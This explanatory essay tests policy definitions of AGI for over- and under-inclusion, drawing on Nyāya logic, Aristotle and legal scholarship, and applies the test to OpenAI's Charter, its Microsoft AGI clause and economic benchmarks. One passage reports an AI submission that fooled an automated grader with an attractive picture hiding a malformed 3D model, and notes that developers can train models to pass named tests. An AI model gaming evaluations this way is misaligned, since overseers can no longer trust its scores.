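# Over-inclusion and under-inclusion in policy definitions of general intelligence and dangerous AI

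## How to test whether a definition is sound

A policy definition of artificial intelligence (AI) is the wording that a law, contract, company safety policy or forecasting question uses to set which AI systems it applies to. These definitions use words such as "general", "frontier", "superintelligent" and "dangerous", none of which has a fixed technical meaning. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, covers 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. In law, a definition is over-inclusive if it covers systems that its drafters had no reason to cover, and under-inclusive if it leaves out systems that they did have reason to cover. Philosophers of the Nyāya school in India worked out a stricter version of this test centuries ago, and they recognised a further fault, in which a definition covers none of the things it should.

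*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) gives a common description of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that achieves or exceeds human performance in a wide range of cognitive tasks. If "human" means an ordinary adult and "a wide range" means a few dozen kinds of task, the leading chatbots of 2026 are already AGI, because they translate, write software and do university mathematics better than most adults. If "human" instead means a practised specialist and "a wide range" means nearly everything specialists do at a desk, including projects that run for months, no existing system qualifies. The same ban on AGI would therefore take everyday products off the market under the first reading and affect nothing now on sale under the second. Calling either result a mistake requires knowing which systems the ban was meant to cover, and the definition doesn't specify them.

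### The Nyāya theory of definition

Nyāya philosophers dealt mainly with logic, knowledge and the rules of debate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analytic Philosophy in Early Modern India* dates their founding text, Gautama's *Nyāya-sūtra*, to about 100 CE. Vātsyāyana, the text's first commentator, described the school's procedure in three steps. One names the thing under discussion, then defines it by stating a characteristic (*lakṣaṇa*) that distinguishes it from everything else. One then examines, by perception, inference and the other recognised sources of knowledge, whether the characteristic does distinguish it.

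Annambhaṭṭa's seventeenth-century *Tarkasaṃgraha*, the most popular handbook of the later school, largely omits the examination of definitions, as Jha points out in *Tarkasangraha*. Annambhaṭṭa moved the difficult discussions into a commentary he wrote himself. Statutes follow much the same pattern, with the definition given alone in an early section and examined later by judges and commentators.

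The stock example is the cow, and Athalye and Bodas, in *Tarka-Sangraha of Annambhatta*, go through the ways of getting it wrong. Someone who defines a cow as a tawny animal leaves out the black, red and white ones. This is under-inclusion (*avyāpti*). Someone who defines it as a horned animal takes in buffaloes, which is over-inclusion (*ativyāpti*). And someone who defines it as an animal with uncloven hoofs has named a property that no cow has at all, which is total failure (*asambhava*). The definition that Nyāya writers accepted was "an animal with a dewlap", the fold of loose skin that hangs from the throat, on the grounds that all cows have one and nothing else does. (Moose and some lizards have dewlaps too, at least in the English sense of the word, so the model definition fails its own test once the examiner has travelled far enough.)

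These faults matter because they break the inference that a definition is meant to support. Gangopadhyaya (1967), in *Nyaya philosophy*, explains that the defining characteristic serves as the reason in an inference whose conclusion is that the object differs from all others. For example, this animal has a dewlap, so it is not a buffalo, a horse or a pot. A modern Sanskrit commentary, translated in Bhakti Tattva's blog article *The lakṣaṇa of a lakṣaṇa*, sets out how each fault breaks the inference in a different place. If the reason is "because it has horns", it also holds for buffaloes, for which the conclusion is false. If the reason is "because it is tawny", the inference cannot be made for a black cow, and if it is "because it has uncloven hoofs", the inference cannot be made for any cow. A regulator similarly reasons that a model has the property in the statute, so it is one of the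 models the statute is for. That conclusion is false for some models if the definition is over-inclusive, while an under-inclusive definition leaves the regulator without an argument for covering a model that plainly belongs.

Nyāya writers usually repaired a faulty definition by adding a qualifier, a phrase that removes one particular counterexample. They defined darkness as the absence of large and illuminating light in general, a definition Athalye and Bodas analyze word by word. "In general" is needed because the absence of one lamp does not make a place dark. "Large" is needed because a place can be dark even with a few stray particles of light in it. "Illuminating" is needed because the school classed gold as a kind of light, so without that word a room containing gold could never count as dark.

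Adding qualifiers to a definition can make it uninformative, as the same school's attempts to define "substance" show. Nyāya philosophers defined it as "that in which qualities reside". But they also held that a newly produced substance has no qualities during the first moment of its existence, so the definition left out every new substance for that moment. They changed it to "that which has a universal found together with qualities", meaning a shared nature such as substancehood, which even a brand-new substance has. This was too wide, because existence is also a universal found together with qualities, and things other than substances exist. So they added "other than existence". Athalye and Bodas remark that the result is almost as verbal as defining a substance as whatever has substancehood. That definition has no counterexamples, but it doesn't explain what a substance is.

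A sound definition must not be circular. *The Nyaya View of Definition* (Chakrabarti, 2017) distinguishes three forms of circularity. In self-dependence, the term appears in its own definition, as in "a general model is one with general abilities". In mutual dependence, two terms are defined by each other, as they would be in a statute that defined a frontier developer as a company that trains frontier models, and a frontier model as whatever a frontier developer trains. In the third form, the circle runs through a longer chain of definitions. A circular definition can still cover exactly the right cases, as "whatever has cowness" covers all cows and nothing else. It fails because no one can use it to classify an unfamiliar animal.

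Nyāya philosophers also preferred economy, by which Chakrabarti means leaving out anything superfluous, choosing a directly related mark over an indirect one, and choosing a mark that can be known earlier over one known later. This last preference is useful in regulation because a company knows how large a training run it has ordered well before it knows what the resulting model can do.

### The faults in set notation

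Let T be the target class, the systems a definition should pick out given the purpose of the law, contract or question it serves. Let D be the defined class, everything that satisfies the wording. D ∖ T is the part of D outside T, D ∩ T is the part they share, and ∅ is the empty class.

| Verdict | In words | In symbols | Cow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | D and T have exactly the same members | D = T | dewlap |
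| Over-inclusion | D has members outside T | D ∖ T ≠ ∅ | horns |
| Under-inclusion | T has members outside D | T ∖ D ≠ ∅ | tawny |
| Total failure | D and T share no members, though T has some | D ∩ T = ∅, T ≠ ∅ | uncloven hoofs |

The Bhakti Tattva commentary describes soundness as mutual pervasion, meaning that the mark is present wherever the thing is and nowhere else. This is the same as D = T. Śrīharṣa, a medieval critic of Nyāya, and in the twentieth century Ludwig Wittgenstein and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart all gave reasons to doubt that wording can generally achieve this.

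A definition can be both over-inclusive and under-inclusive, and in practice this often happens. Defining a cow as a "tawny animal" leaves out black cows and includes lions. Athalye and Bodas note that total failure is, formally, only the extreme case of under-inclusion. It is worth a separate name because the remedy differs. Drafters can widen a law that covers some of the right systems, but they have to discard one that covers none. Until they do, that law may also cause harm by covering the wrong systems, just as defining cows by uncloven hoofs includes horses but no cows.

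A definition can be sound even if no existing system meets it. A law against building superintelligence should cover nothing on the day it passes, since otherwise it has come too late, and its definition is then "empty so far". An inspector who checked every existing system could easily confuse this with total failure, because in both cases no system of the feared kind would meet the definition. If such a system were built, a definition that is empty so far would cover it, and one that is a total failure would not. In symbols, with E for the systems that exist now, "empty so far" means that D ∩ E = ∅ although D ∩ T ≠ ∅.

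Schuett takes a definition of automated decision-making from European data-protection guidance, which describes it as the ability to make decisions "by technological means without human involvement". Which systems this covers depends on what "involvement" means. If it means that a person reviews each decision, many systems qualify. If it means any human contribution, no system qualifies or ever will, since somebody designed it and switched it on.

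Here D and T have to range over possible systems as well as existing ones, which goes beyond classical Nyāya. Its logicians disliked reasoning about unreal things. Gangopadhyaya asks whether any sane man would try to prove that a sky-flower, the school's standard example of something that does not exist, is fragrant. The cow test assumes that there are cows to check, but AGI and superintelligence may not exist yet. If superintelligence does not exist and T contained only existing systems, T would be empty, and every definition of superintelligence would cover either nothing or only the wrong things.

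The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) calls a definition extensionally adequate if it has no actual counterexamples, and intensionally adequate if it has no possible ones. Defining George Washington as "the first President of the United States" is extensionally adequate but not intensionally adequate, because someone else could have held the office first. Policy probably needs a standard between the two. A statute is bad if its definition will have a dozen counterexamples within a year, but a drafter does not have to provide for every logically possible machine. It seems enough to consider the systems that someone might plausibly build while the rule is in force.

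A vaguely worded definition does not fix a single defined class D. The definition of AGI at the start of this section has at least two, one that contains many existing chatbots and one that is still empty. Any verdict on such a definition applies to only one reading of it, so a critic and a defender can both be right if each picks the reading that suits them.

### Aristotle, stipulation and explication

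Aristotle took a definition to be a phrase that signifies a thing's essence, or what it is to be that thing. A definition usually gives a genus, the wider kind to which the thing belongs, and a differentia, which distinguishes it from the rest of that kind. In the stock example, a human being is an animal (genus) that is rational (differentia). Book VI of his *Topics*, a fourth-century BC manual for debaters, lists many ways to attack an opponent's definition. The attacker can show that the definition does not cover everything the name applies to (under-inclusion) or that it also covers other things (over-inclusion). The attacker can also object that it puts the thing in the wrong genus or in none, that it fits exactly but fails to state the essence, or that it is obscure or padded.

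Aristotle also required a definition to use terms that are prior to and better known than the term it explains, and he recognized that a definition can be circular without appearing so. For example, defining the sun as the star that appears by day is circular, because day is the time when the sun is up.

An Indian and a Greek examiner would both refuse to define a cow by its horns or its tawny colour, and both would reject a circular definition. They would disagree about the dewlap, which for Aristotle is at best a property that happens to belong to all cows and only to cows, and so does not explain what a cow is. Nyāya philosophers accepted such a mark as a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls their conception "diagnostic" as opposed to "essentialist", because the mark identifies a thing as a symptom identifies a condition. Chakrabarti notes that a thing can therefore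 have several good definitions, while Aristotle insisted on one, because each thing has one essence. Athalye and Bodas, who had English logic in mind, thought the Indian idea somewhat narrow, since it served more to exclude other things than to give an accurate notion of the thing itself.

The narrow idea seems more useful for regulation. Many AI rules rely on a proxy, a measurable property that stands in for the property that matters. The most common proxy is training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model. On the diagnostic view, a compute threshold is a good definition if the models above it are the ones that need regulating, and someone has to check whether they are. An Aristotelian could reject the proxy just because large amounts of calculation are not what makes a model dangerous, but that objection is irrelevant on the diagnostic view.

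Later Western writers distinguished several kinds of definition. A real definition comes from investigating the thing, as when a chemist finds out what gold is. A nominal definition explains what a word means. A stipulative definition assigns a meaning without claiming to match earlier usage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "raimex", a word invented to mean a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. Because the meaning is stipulated, nobody can object that raimexes are really something else.

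Statutory definitions are mostly stipulative. If a legislature defines "frontier model" as a model above a certain size, the definition isn't refuted by engineers using the phrase differently. But it can still be wrong if the models it covers are a poor match for the legislature's reason for regulating them. Drafters also can't ignore ordinary usage entirely. As the Institute for Law & AI warns, courts in many jurisdictions interpret legal terms by their ordinary meaning, so a law that just refers to "advanced AI" may end up with a scope that no expert intended.

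Rudolf Carnap's notion of explication describes this partly free activity better than pure stipulation does. To explicate a concept is to replace a rough everyday notion with a more exact one. *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) sets four criteria for the new concept. It should be similar enough to the old concept to replace it in most cases. It should be exact, with explicit rules for its use. It should be fruitful, meaning that it allows many general statements. And it should be as simple as the other three criteria permit. Carnap's example was "fish". Everyday speech once counted whales as fish, but zoologists adopted a narrower concept that excludes them, which was not a defect because more general truths hold of the narrower class. On Carnap's view, a critic who shows that a legal definition of AGI departs from what AI researchers mean by the term must also show that the departure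 makes the definition less suited to its purpose.

### Legal requirements

Schuett lists six requirements that a legal definition must meet, with AI regulation in mind, and traces them to European and American law. A definition must not be over-inclusive, because that violates the principle of proportionality in Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union, which forbids Union action that exceeds what its objectives require. It must not be under-inclusive, or the law will be ineffective. It must also be precise and understandable, as required by the European principle of legal certainty and the American vagueness doctrine. The US Supreme Court held in 1926 that a statute violates due process if people of common intelligence have to guess at its meaning. The last two requirements, which Schuett treats more as good legislative practice than as binding law, are that the definition be practicable,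 meaning that it can be applied with little effort using normally available information, and flexible, meaning that it still works as technology advances.

The list usefully covers more than the three faults, because a definition could match its target class exactly and still make bad law if no court could work out what falls under it. The Institute for Law & AI mentions another possible requirement, that developers should be able to tell in advance, ideally before building a model, whether the rules will apply. It also notes that the requirements may conflict. A fixed number is precise but goes out of date, and replacing it with a phrase like "highly capable" avoids that problem but leaves the cutoff unclear.

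Schuett checked existing definitions of AI against the list, and most did badly. Definitions based on achieving goals in the world are over-inclusive because they cover programs that play games. They are also under-inclusive because they tend to leave out systems that fail dangerously. A self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians does not achieve its goals, so it falls outside the definition, even though one would want a law to cover it. Schuett acknowledges that these verdicts are subjective and that yes-or-no answers simplify matters.

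Schuett advised against using "AI" to set the scope of a law and recommended naming the sources of risk instead: how developers built a system, what people use it for, and what it can do. Combining these narrows the scope. For example, a rule could cover only facial recognition systems that are used in law enforcement and built with supervised learning (a method that trains a program on labelled examples). For AGI, Schuett doubted that any definition of generality could be precise enough and proposed defining a capability that might lead to AGI, namely recursive self-improvement, "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance".

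That proposal has trouble meeting Schuett's own first requirement. A chess program that gets stronger by playing against itself iteratively improves its own performance, and so does a spam filter that retrains on the messages its users flag. Schuett presumably meant the much smaller class of systems that improve their own ability to improve, but the wording does not limit the definition to them. Naming the capability that worries people is sensible, but it does little to solve the drafting problem.

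### Where the target class comes from

A critic who calls a definition over- or under-inclusive is comparing the class of systems it covers (D) with the class it is meant to cover (T). The wording determines only D. If the critic also infers T from the wording, the two classes match automatically and no definition can ever fail. If the critic takes T from private intuition about what "really" counts as AGI, the charge is only a difference in taste. The critic needs an account of T that does not depend on the wording and that the other side has some reason to accept.

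In Nyāya debate, an argument had to rest on a corroborative instance (*dṛṣṭānta*), which Gangopadhyaya renders as an object about which the layman and the expert do not disagree. Without one, a debater could neither establish a thesis nor refute an opponent. The rule was about inference in general, but it carries over to definitions because the school treated a defining mark as the reason in an inference. A buffalo works as a counterexample to a definition of "cow" that includes it because everyone already agrees that a buffalo is not a cow. Vātsyāyana also objected to debaters who claim only to find faults and to hold no thesis, since anyone who points to a fault is committed at least to its being one. Similarly, a person who calls a definition of dangerous AI too broad is claiming that some of the AI it covers is not dangerous.

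Lawyers usually agree that testing a definition starts with the law's purpose. Schuett calls a definition over-inclusive if it covers cases "not in need of regulation according to the regulation's objective". The same definition can therefore be sound in one statute and faulty in another. For example, Schuett defines physical interaction as the ability to perceive the physical environment with sensors and manipulate it with effectors, and observes that this covers both industrial robots and vending machines. A law about crushing injuries in factories has no need to cover vending machines, but they may be the main thing a law about access for disabled customers needs to cover.

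Comparing a definition with its purpose can expose flaws in wording that looked reasonable. The Institute for Law & AI gives the Outer Space Treaty as an example of a proxy that failed to match its goal. The treaty's drafters in the 1960s wanted to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space, so they banned placing them "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a bombardment system that could carry nuclear weapons through space without, strictly speaking, putting them in orbit. The definition was therefore under-inclusive for its purpose.

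The other case is the American export controls on "high-performance computers" in the 1990s, which initially set the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second. As chips got faster, the government had to raise the threshold six times within a decade. Even so, the controls became steadily worse at keeping computing power from adversaries, and they held back the domestic industry. Unlike a fixed physical trait, a number in a statute may no longer reflect what it stood for after a year or two.

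A law's purpose does not fully determine its target class. A statute may have several purposes, or one so broad ("to promote safe innovation") that almost any target class would fit. Arguments that seem to be about a definition are also often about facts. For example, if a law exists to prevent attacks with biological weapons, whether a model belongs to the target class depends on how much it would help an attacker, and informed people who agree on the law's purpose can disagree about that.

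Outside legislation, a definition has to be tested against something other than a statute's objective. For a contract, this is the bargain the parties meant to strike; for a company's safety policy, the harms the company undertook to prevent; and for a forecasting question, what its readers hoped to learn from the answer.

### Some terms from AI

A *model* is the trained core of an AI system. It is a large collection of numbers, called parameters, that training has adjusted until the outputs are useful. The *system* is the model together with its interface, tools and safeguards. One model can be part of many systems, so it matters whether a rule applies to models or to systems.

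*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Its unit is the *FLOP*, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. The similar abbreviation FLOPS, or FLOP/s, refers to speed in operations per second, the kind of measure that the export controls of the 1990s used. Engineers commonly estimate a language model's training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer can calculate this before training starts, which explains much of the appeal of compute as a proxy.

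A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmarks let people check vague claims about ability, but the Institute for Law & AI notes that researchers dispute whether a test designed for people, such as a bar exam, measures the same thing when a machine takes it.

*AGI* means, roughly, AI as capable as people across most kinds of mental work. Writers use the term inconsistently and interchangeably with "strong AI" and "human-level AI", and they disagree about exactly what it should mean. *Superintelligence* is AI that exceeds people across most or all kinds of mental work. Definitions differ on how far it must exceed them, and on whether the comparison is with ordinary adults, the best expert in each field, or everyone working together.

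## OpenAI's definition of AGI and its contract with Microsoft

In April 2018, OpenAI published a Charter of principles for developing AGI, which it defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A year later it began a partnership with Microsoft, which would lose rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed. The contract later used a different test from the Charter's, and by September 2026, when OpenAI's president announced the "AGI era", no payment depended on AGI any more.

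OpenAI made promises in its Charter that depend on the definition of AGI. It promised to use any influence it gained over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all. It also promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI said it worried that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. The target class is therefore roughly the systems that would be dangerous to race to build and whose deployment would affect everyone.

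The definition excludes at least one kind of system in that class: a system that does AI research better than any human team and does nothing else. AI research employs a tiny part of the workforce, so such a system would not outperform people at most work. Yet few systems would be more dangerous to race to build. The two-year trigger partly corrects this under-inclusion, because a project with such a system would probably have a better-than-even chance of building full AGI soon. The promise about deployment has no such trigger and would not apply.

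### The Charter definition, phrase by phrase

"Highly autonomous" might mean able to finish a day's work alone, given a complete brief and all the files, or able to find out what needs doing, which is a large part of most jobs. Current models are much better at the first than the second. The plural "systems" leaves open whether one system has to do all the work. A thousand narrow programs, one for each occupation, could jointly outperform people at most work without any of them having general ability. Including them looks like over-inclusion in a definition of *general* intelligence, but it may not be a fault for the Charter's purposes, because together they would upset the economy about as much as a single general system would.

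As in other definitions of AGI, the meaning of "outperform humans" depends on whether the humans are ordinary adults, practised specialists or the best in each field. Professionals also now use AI in their work, and if the comparison is with a lawyer who uses the latest model, the standard rises with every release. It is also unclear whether a system outperforms people if its work is usually a little better but occasionally disastrous.

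"Most" can refer to tasks, hours or wages. Suppose an economy consists of 100 tasks. Sixty are routine and take two hours each at $25 an hour. Forty are specialist tasks and take two and a half hours each at $70 an hour. A system does better than people at every routine task and at none of the specialist ones. Its share of the work is the total weight of the tasks it does better than people, divided by the total weight of all tasks. Each task's weight is 1 when counting tasks, its hours when counting hours, and its hours times the hourly wage when counting wages.

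| Weight | Tasks the system wins | Whole economy | Share | "Most"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 60 | 100 | 60% | yes |
| Hours | 120 | 220 | 55% | yes |
| Wages | $3,000 | $10,000 | 30% | no |

The same system is therefore AGI by tasks and by hours, but not by wages. Another weakness of counting tasks is that someone has to decide what counts as one task. If a statistician splits each specialist task into two, the system outperforms humans on 60 of 140 tasks, or 43%, and is no longer AGI by that measure. Splitting tasks doesn't change the shares of hours or wages.

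Weighting by wages seems closest to the phrase "economically valuable", but the result depends on which prices are used. Suppose the system does the routine tasks for a tenth of what people charged and the market price falls to match. The routine work is then worth $300 in an economy of $7,300, and the system's share drops from 30% to 4% even though the system is as capable as before. In general, when a machine does a job better and more cheaply than people, the job stops paying much, and the work that still pays well tends to be work people still do better. If "economically valuable" means valuable at current prices, then no system could keep meeting the definition once prices had adjusted, however capable it was. The definition would then fail almost completely, because it would exclude the systems that had transformed the economy.

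Using the prices of a fixed year avoids this, but it also fixes the list of jobs. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues point out in *Remote Labor Index*, their 2025 study of freelance work, that the electronic calculator took over the work of human calculators, who then retrained for jobs it could not do. A system that could do every job of 2018 but learn none of the jobs of 2030 would pass a test at 2018 prices, although it would lack much of what people mean by general intelligence.

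Rebecca Johnson, an expert in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects to defining AGI by economic value at all. Johnson told Information Age that what counts as valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and that the definition ranks productivity above care, responsibility and ethical judgement. For example, a nurse earns a wage for looking after an elderly man, but the same work has no market price when his child does it. These arguments are a good reason not to treat the Charter's definition as a theory of intelligence, but they are a weaker objection to its use in the Charter, because someone worried about a race for economic power has reason to care about what the market pays for.

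### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Two benchmarks come close to measuring what the Charter's phrase describes, and their results differ greatly. One is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers 44 occupations, which are the mainly digital ones with the largest total wages in each of the nine sectors that individually contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Professionals from these occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's, without being told which was which.

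The Remote Labor Index comes from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI. Mazeika and colleagues used jobs that clients had already paid for, buying most of their 240 projects from freelancers, each with the client's brief, the input files and the finished work. Three evaluators judged whether a "reasonable client" would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work.

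| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, written by professionals | 240, mostly past freelance projects |
| Typical output | documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, designs |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Success | as good as or better than the expert's work | a client would accept it, and it is at least as good as the professional's |
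| Top score, October 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Top score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

The February scores come from *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026). AI systems did most economically valuable work at least as well as professionals on GDPval, but almost none on the Remote Labor Index. Even on GDPval, the result can depend on whether "outperform" includes ties. The leading model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, won 60% of its comparisons with professionals and tied 14%. GPT-5.2 at its "xhigh" setting won 50% and tied 21%, so it did better than professionals on most tasks only if ties are counted.

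By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had raised the top score on the Remote Labor Index to 15.8%. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gave the figure as 16.1% that month. In *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the Center for AI Safety also reported 8.3% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Some of the rise may reflect a better set-up. The models had up to 24 hours for each project, more than thirty professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticised the work until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. "Systems" in the Charter presumably includes such equipment, so a system could become AGI because someone gave an existing model better software.

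Project length explains little of the gap between the benchmarks, even though the freelance projects take people about four times as long. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models win less often on longer tasks, but on the Remote Labor Index the success rate does not fall as projects get longer. The kind of work probably matters more. Models are good at text and office documents but much worse at animation and architectural drawings, which require looking at the result and noticing errors such as a misplaced wall.

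GDPval is closer to the Charter's "most economically valuable work", because OpenAI chose the occupations by their wages, while the Remote Labor Index is closer to "highly autonomous", because the AI has to complete a whole project to a client's standard. GDPval supplies the full context with each task. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their length, omitting details such as where in the files to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble working out the missing context.

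Neither benchmark can settle whether an AI system meets OpenAI's definition of AGI. Brand and Burnham, who work with the research organisation Epoch AI, expect that high scores would change how professionals work without showing that AI could replace them, because the tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions. Both benchmarks leave out physical work and most work that depends on talking to other people. Workers in GDPval's 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, well under half of American wages, so even a perfect score would not show that AI outperforms humans at most work as measured by wages.

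The choice of weights also makes a difference in real data. In the first round of the Remote Labor Index, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects, but these were worth $1,720 out of $143,991, or 1.2% of the value. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed 2.1% of the projects, but Sonnet's were worth about 50% more than Grok's. The choice between counting projects and counting dollars does not affect whether a system is AGI at scores this low, but it would at around 50%.

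### The AGI clause in the Microsoft contract

In July 2019 OpenAI announced that Microsoft was investing in the company and that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The word "pre-AGI" reflected a clause, described by Willison (2026) in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, that would void Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. Microsoft could profit from earlier products, while OpenAI would keep AGI itself out of any one company's commercial control. The contract's target class was therefore the systems that the parties thought too important to license like ordinary software.

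The announcement contained no test for AGI, so the Charter's wording was the nearest thing to one. Its ambiguities now had financial consequences, because an early date for AGI would free OpenAI from its obligations, while a late date would protect Microsoft's investment. In the example above, OpenAI's lawyers would want to count tasks rather than wages, and Microsoft's would want the reverse. Microsoft had slightly helped OpenAI's case by publishing a paper that found "sparks of AGI" in OpenAI's GPT-4 (Fortune, 2025).

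In 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to define AGI in terms of profit, according to a December 2024 report in The Information that Willison quotes. Under the agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, about $100 billion.

The reported $100 billion profit test makes sense as a financial term because it protects the investors' maximum return before anyone can cut them off, but it is over-inclusive as a definition of AGI. Suppose OpenAI built a program that could only place advertisements, and it made a profit of $10 billion a year. After ten years, the program would count as AGI. The test concerns total profits and sets no time limit, so any product with steady and sufficiently large profits would eventually meet it.

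The profit test is also under-inclusive, because even a system that surpassed everyone at everything could fail it if there were competition. If three rivals had equally capable systems, the price would fall towards the cost of running them, and none of the companies might be able to make $100 billion from its system. The same software could then count as AGI if a monopolist owned it but not if it had competitors. A system that OpenAI gave away free, in keeping with its mission, could still pass, since the test requires only the *ability* to generate profits. But the word "ability" gives up most of the precision that a number was supposed to provide, because accountants can count past profits but can only forecast what a system would be able to earn.

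### A panel without a published criterion

In October 2025, the companies signed a new agreement, which OpenAI (2025) described in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*. Under its terms, an "independent expert panel" would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft would also keep its exclusive rights until AGI, including the right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through its Azure cloud service.

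The announcement gave no criterion for the panel to apply. In February 2026 the two companies said in a joint statement, quoted by Willison, that "AGI definition and processes are unchanged". The contract therefore defined AGI, but outsiders could not tell whether the definition was still the profit test, the Charter's wording or something else.

A panel needs a definition of AGI before it can verify that AGI has arrived. If the contract gives the panel criteria, those criteria are the real definition, and all the questions about tasks, wages and humans apply to them. If the contract leaves the criteria to the panel, AGI is whatever the panel calls AGI, which is circular. Outsiders can use that definition to classify a system after the panel has voted, but panel members can't use it to decide how to vote, and nobody could show that they had voted wrongly.

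The panel would verify a declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI, but the published terms did not provide for Microsoft or anyone else to request a verdict. A system that OpenAI chose not to declare would therefore never come before the panel, however capable it was.

There is still a good case for defining AGI by a procedure. Nobody in 2025 could describe in detail a system that didn't exist yet, and a developer can train a model to pass whatever test the contract names. The Center for AI Safety ran into this kind of problem with its automated judge for the Remote Labor Index, which it tuned to match human verdicts on earlier models and then applied to newer ones. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted about 6%. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive AI-generated picture of a bathroom with a malformed 3D model. People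 who opened the 3D model could see the problem, and a panel could likewise consider evidence that the contract's drafters had not foreseen.

Mazeika and colleagues had also tried detailed written criteria, and found that work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. They switched to overall judgement, and their evaluators agreed with one another 94% of the time. High agreement was likely, because almost all the work failed, and evaluators who reject nearly everything will usually agree. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's work becomes more complex. But evaluators using overall judgement did catch failures that the written criteria missed.

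For a contract, a single answer that both sides will accept also matters more than a true theory of intelligence. An independent panel could provide that answer, and it would take the final decision away from OpenAI, which stood to gain from declaring AGI. The 2030 limit on research rights also reduced the harm the panel could do by delaying or refusing to confirm AGI.

This seems to me a convincing case for having a panel, but a weak one for having a panel with no published criterion.

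The evaluators for the Remote Labor Index had a specific question to answer (whether a reasonable client would accept the work) and a professional's version for comparison. The AGI panel had no public equivalent of either. Nyāya debaters needed an example that both laymen and experts accepted, and there is no agreed example of AGI. A panel could manage without one if the contract stated the question it had to answer and required it to publish its reasons, so that people could at least check whether its verdicts were consistent.

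### The end of the clause

The panel's criterion soon stopped mattering. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI announced in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2026) that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The percentage, which the news report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* put at 20%, stayed the same, but the total was now capped. Microsoft kept a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but it was no longer exclusive. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect.

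The 2030 date and the cap are much easier to apply than a definition of AGI, and the date needs no expert panel to verify it. The new terms also avoid both faults of the profit test in determining how long Microsoft should receive payments. OpenAI gave greater predictability as one of its reasons for the change.

But the new terms do not serve the 2019 clause's purpose of keeping AGI out of a commercial licence, because AGI might arrive before the date they set. The companies had mostly given up that aim six months earlier, when their October 2025 agreement extended Microsoft's rights through 2032 to include models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". By the time the clause was removed, it mainly governed revenue, research secrets and exclusivity. The companies could use fixed dates for these instead of defining AGI, because they no longer wanted to exclude it from the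 licence.

Altman also published new company principles that April. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) described them as focusing less on AGI than the Charter had.

### The "AGI era"

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told CNBC in August 2025 that AGI was "not a super useful term", according to the blog Tech Trenches. He criticised the term more strongly in a podcast interview that, according to Sources' *Trailer*, was scheduled for release on 1 September 2026. Information Age quotes him as calling AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", while also suggesting that it was "sort of" here, or at least close. Asked what a declaration of AGI would mean, he said it would have no significance.

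Two days later, OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model. Greg Brockman, the company's president, closed the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). He said he personally thought OpenAI had reached AGI, but left it "up to the reader to decide" (Constantin, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026).

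Readers had two of OpenAI's own definitions to judge by. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, compared the announcement with the Charter's wording. Constantin used the phrase "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", from OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI*. This shorter phrase avoids the problem with prices and wages, but only by dropping everything measurable. Johnson asked which humans it refers to, what the systems have to be smarter at, and with what tools.

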